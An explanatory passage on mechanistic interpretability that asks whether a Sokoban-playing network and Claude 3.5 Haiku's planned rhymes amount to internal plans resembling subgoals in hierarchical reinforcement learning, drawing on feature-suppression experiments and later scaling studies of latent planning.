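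On this account, the path channels work more like shared memory than a message from one component to another. In each round, the same weights read the plan from the previous round and write an extended version. Some other part must eventually turn the plan into a move. That part only reads the plan, so it faintly resembles a worker, but no separate manager gives it a goal and waits for the result.

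The Sokoban plan also differs from a subgoal in its content. A manager in HIRO or Director specifies a state, and the worker chooses how to reach it. The Sokoban plan already includes the route, down to the direction of each push, so very little is left to decide. A decoded arrow is closer to an instruction for one step than to a subgoal such as "get this box onto that target".

The network's design also helped. Its activations have the same 8 by 8 layout as the board, and it applies the same weights at every square, so it had a place to store facts about each square. Nobody designed it to store future pushes there, and in that sense the plan emerged. A network without this layout might store its plan in a form that is much harder to find.

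Researchers could narrow the question by inserting the finished plan from one copy of the network into another copy whose planning weights they had disabled, then checking whether the second copy carried it out. If it did, the part of the network that acts would be separable from the part that plans, even though training had never required two parts.

### Planned rhymes in language models

In language models, something like a target can also precede the steps towards it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) is Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word, without much forethought.

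Instead, at the beginning of the second line, they found activity related to the rhyme. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers can associate with a concept. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the feature for words that rhyme with "it" made the model end the line with "jaguar". When the researchers suppressed only the feature for "rabbit", the line ended with "habit". These interventions support the second claim for the final word.

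Later studies disagree somewhat about how far such planning goes. *What's the plan?* (2026) used steering to test 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports evidence of implicit planning across that range. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes a specific later word and also shapes the words before it. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size. A model that planned to write "accountant" wrote "an" before it instead of "a". When writing couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

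The comparison with subgoals depends on that second condition. A model that picks "rabbit" early and then writes an ordinary line until the last word has stored a target without working towards it. If choosing "rabbit" also leads the model to use "hunger" and "starving" earlier in the line, the target is guiding the steps, as a subgoal guides a worker. Even then, the same network picks the word and writes the line. A transformer can look back at its activations for earlier words, so the beginning of the line could store the target and later positions could read it, but both use the same weights. Suppressing a feature shows that the line's ending depends on it, but not that the network has separate parts for setting and pursuing targets.
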